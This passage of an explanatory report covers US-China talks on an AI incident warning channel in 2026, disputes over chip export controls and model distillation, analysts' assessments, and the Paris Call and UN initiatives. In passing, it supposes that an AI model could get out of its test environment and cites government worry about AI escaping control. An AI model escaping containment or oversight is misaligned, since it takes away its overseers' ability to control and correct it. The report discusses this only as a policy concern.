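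The governments also kept their hardest disputes out of the AI talks. Greer said that US controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls further. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

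The United States and China also disagree about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors, but the technique is common and not illegal in itself. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as standard practice (Reuters, November 2026). The accusation did not stop the talks in New York 12 days later, which suggests that both sides wanted to keep the dispute separate from the talks.

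Distillation could still make a warning system harder to run. A useful incident report might have to explain how a model got out of its test environment or what it did next. An American company that believes Chinese competitors are copying its models through distillation will be reluctant to let its government pass on those details.

The Chinese and American governments both gave safety as a reason for policies that would also help them compete. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The ministries said they wanted to reduce the risk of AI escaping control or spreading improperly. That may be sincere, but the controls could also keep valuable technology from foreign competitors. Bessent said after the Shenzhen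 summit that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead.

Bessent saw no conflict between competing and agreeing that people should control major military operations. Rivals can indeed agree on a narrow rule while competing over everything else, as the superpowers did over reactor accidents. But neither government appears to have given up anything valuable for safety, such as time, trade secrets or part of its lead. At least one probably would have if the shared danger had outweighed competition in 2026.

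### How analysts judged the channel

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the channel set a precedent that other countries might follow. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the working groups and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make good relations outlast the two leaders' friendship. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) considered the AI dialogue more important in the long run than the tariff truce.

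Nuclear history gives Wang's argument some support, because in 1986 governments relied on an agency and guidelines that already existed. Kelly and colleagues similarly think the two countries need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. That habit requires regular meetings between the people who would handle an incident, but there is no clear public record of the one meeting promised for 2026.

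California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might move slowly, and that his state could go first and build trust. California is home to many leading AI companies and already receives their incident reports. It could compare methods with Chinese experts, but it cannot commit the United States to warn China of anything.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is, and a government that thinks one is unlikely has little reason to risk its lead.

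Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that the two countries have no common criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, suggested starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way. EconoTimes summarises both views.

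The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the hopeful analysts mostly judge the channel by what it might become and the doubtful ones by what it can do now. A published threshold, named contact points and a joint exercise would answer much of LaRoche's objection without requiring either country to slow down. Kreps's objection would remain, because it concerns measures that require greater sacrifices.

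Abiri argues in Caixin that the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a system. Governments would find such requirements harder to agree on than warnings, since they could delay new models. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models is related, but it would not oblige anyone to use those methods.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Some governments tried to include more countries. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promoted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".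 They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The United States and China, the two governments most able to regulate the leading developers, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. The Call still suits AI better than a treaty between states would in one way, because companies hold most of the information about AI incidents and some of them made the promise themselves. OpenAI could in principle warn Canada of an accident directly, without waiting for the American government to learn of it.

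Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards. Four days after Trump's speech, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026), but he cannot oblige the United States to join.
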